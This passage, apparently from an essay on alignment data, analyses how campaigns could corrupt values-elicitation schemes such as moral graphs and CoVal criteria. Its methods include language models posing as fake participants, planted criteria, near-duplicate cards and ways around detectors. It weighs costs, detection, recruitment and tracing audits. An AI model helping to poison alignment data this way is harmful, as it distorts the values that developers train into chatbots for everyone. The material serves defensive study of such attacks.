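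The verified participants' values would then have more influence, which could distort the ranking if those participants differed from other people. Farach-Colton and colleagues prove that a variant called Min-PPR, which they describe as the form of PageRank Google used, resists spam and avoids large distortions. Their proof requires the reader's path to settle quickly into its long-run pattern, whatever page it started from. That condition holds for many social networks, but the trial's moral graph had only 85 cards and 100 arrows, so a developer would need to check whether it holds there.

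Even if the starting cards are trusted, fake participants can vote on arrows between genuine cards, so the developer also has to prevent one party from controlling many voters.

### What a fake participant costs

A campaign that faked values interviews by hand would have to coach people or type the answers itself. Faking 500 interviews of 15 minutes each would cost $1,500 in labour alone, assuming a wage of $12 an hour.

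A language model can do most of this work. Even GPT-4, which ran the trial's interviews and wrote its first-person transition stories, could probably have played the participants. A model can describe what people who live by a value notice without having lived by it, because its training text contains many accounts of such experiences. The interviewer may also help by adding details the participant never mentioned, as the chatbot did in the printed transcript.

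Klingefjord and colleagues report that their process uses about 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words that a model reads or writes) per participant. If a campaign used a model to play each fake participant, and that model used another 35,000 tokens at an assumed price of $5 per million, each interview would cost the campaign about 18 cents and 500 would cost under $90. Faking comparison labels would still be cheaper, but the saving would be trivial compared with the cost of obtaining 500 accounts that pass a recruitment panel's identity checks. The campaign would need those accounts either way.

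The argument that a value is hard to fake because it has to be lived by is more convincing for speeches than for answers written by software. It may also apply to a human impostor in a hurry. But a fluent answer with a plausible personal story is weak evidence that a real person gave it.

Developers could look for signs of automation, such as interviews that share unusual phrases or tell the same story with different names, but a campaign can vary its instructions to avoid such repetition. Fake participants might also be too consistent. On divisive questions in the kidney studies, people didn't give their usual answer 12% to 14% of the time, so an account that always did might look suspicious. Once developers check for this, though, a campaign can program in some inconsistency.

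Detection also becomes less useful when fake participants are rare. Suppose 20 of 500 participants are fake, and a detector identifies 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the honest ones. Removing everyone it flagged would exclude 18 fake participants and 24 honest ones. It could also introduce a new bias if, for example, the detector often flagged people who write formally in a second language.

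Developers can avoid some manipulation by choosing participants instead of letting them volunteer. A campaign can't easily flood a deliberative poll, because the organisers invite a random sample and meet them in person. Online panels make recruitment cheaper, but the developer then depends on the panel to keep fake accounts out. If 2% of the panel's accounts belong to a campaign, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten of them.

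### The same accounts, used on labels

If 20 of the roughly 1,000 people in the original CoVal study were fake, and each answered 16 prompts without overlapping, they would reach 320 of the 986 prompts, or nearly a third. About 17 people ranked four answers to each prompt, so one dishonest ranking could shift an answer's average position by less than 0.2 places. But a fake participant could also write a criterion worth 10 points, as much as a criterion that 16 honest people had rated +5.

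CoVal's published formula gives written-in criteria so much weight before anyone else has rated them that a single false reason can do much more damage than a single false ranking. If other participants rated every criterion, one fake account would have about as much influence through its reasons as through its rankings.

Labels can also be vulnerable to a small number of people. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' worst case, a single rater could ruin the result, whereas Wu had to reverse 16% or more of the labels at random to halve the gap in scores. A real campaign would probably fall between these two cases.

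Comparison labels are also vulnerable, because near-copies of one answer can change the scores of others. Developers can often merge exact copies, but Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are harder to handle. CoVal-full has the same problem with reworded criteria, and PageRank has it with invented cards.

In ordinary preference training, the developer's model writes the answers and raters only choose between them. To add copies of an answer, a campaign would have to influence that model or submit many prompts or answers through a public product. When a developer asks for written reasons, participants write the items that the system counts, so a campaign can write the copies itself.

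Written text makes some attacks easier to notice. If a criterion requires the chatbot to recommend a particular company's products, anyone who reads it can see the problem. A comparison label that favours the answer mentioning that company may look like an ordinary preference. CoVal has about 15,000 criteria, which is few enough to read, but reading millions would be much harder.

This advantage disappears when participants only rate or vote on reasons. Sara's false "no" to p looks the same as Tom's honest one, and a −10 rating comes with no more explanation than a comparison label. Asking Sara to justify her vote would give an auditor more to examine, but a language model could write a plausible justification for either answer.

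### Tracing a result back to its sources

A developer who can't identify every fake participant can still find out whose input determined a result. Klingefjord and colleagues say that anyone can trace each winning value in their graph back to individual participants. An auditor could use that record to remove a group of participants, such as everyone who joined on one day or through one recruiter, and recalculate the ranking. In the PageRank example, removing the two invented cards would move F from first place back to the bottom.

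A surprising change can also come from sincere participants. Everyone who joined on one day might have come from the same religious community and shared an uncommon value. The auditor would need to investigate further before excluding them as fake.

Auditors can start with the cards most useful to a campaign. Min-PPR comes with a calculation of how much each page matters to a spammer, and Farach-Colton and colleagues propose using it to decide where to look for spam. An auditor of a moral graph could use a similar calculation to find the few cards whose arrows most influence the winner.

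Developers can record who supplied each comparison label, as they can with stated reasons, and remove a suspicious group of raters. But to find out how that group affected the chatbot, they often have to retrain the reward model, whereas recalculating a graph of 85 cards takes almost no time. The graph also shows which value gained from the suspicious votes, which developers using labels have to infer from changes in the scores of many answers.

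Tracing creates a privacy risk, because participants in values interviews may reveal things they would never want linked to their names, such as having had an abortion. A developer could have a separate organisation check participants' identities and give each one a single-use code. If the two organisations kept their records apart, the developer would know that every interview came from a different person without knowing who they were.

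A developer could also hire two teams of attackers with equal budgets to make a chatbot adopt the same behaviour, one by corrupting comparison labels and the other by planting reasons. Independent auditors would search for the teams' entries. The developer could then compare how much each team spent, how far the chatbot's behaviour moved, and how many false and honest entries the auditors flagged. Both teams should know exactly how the developer combines people's answers, as Farach-Colton and colleagues assume their spammer does, because a real campaign could read CoVal's formula or the moral graph's rules in the published accounts.
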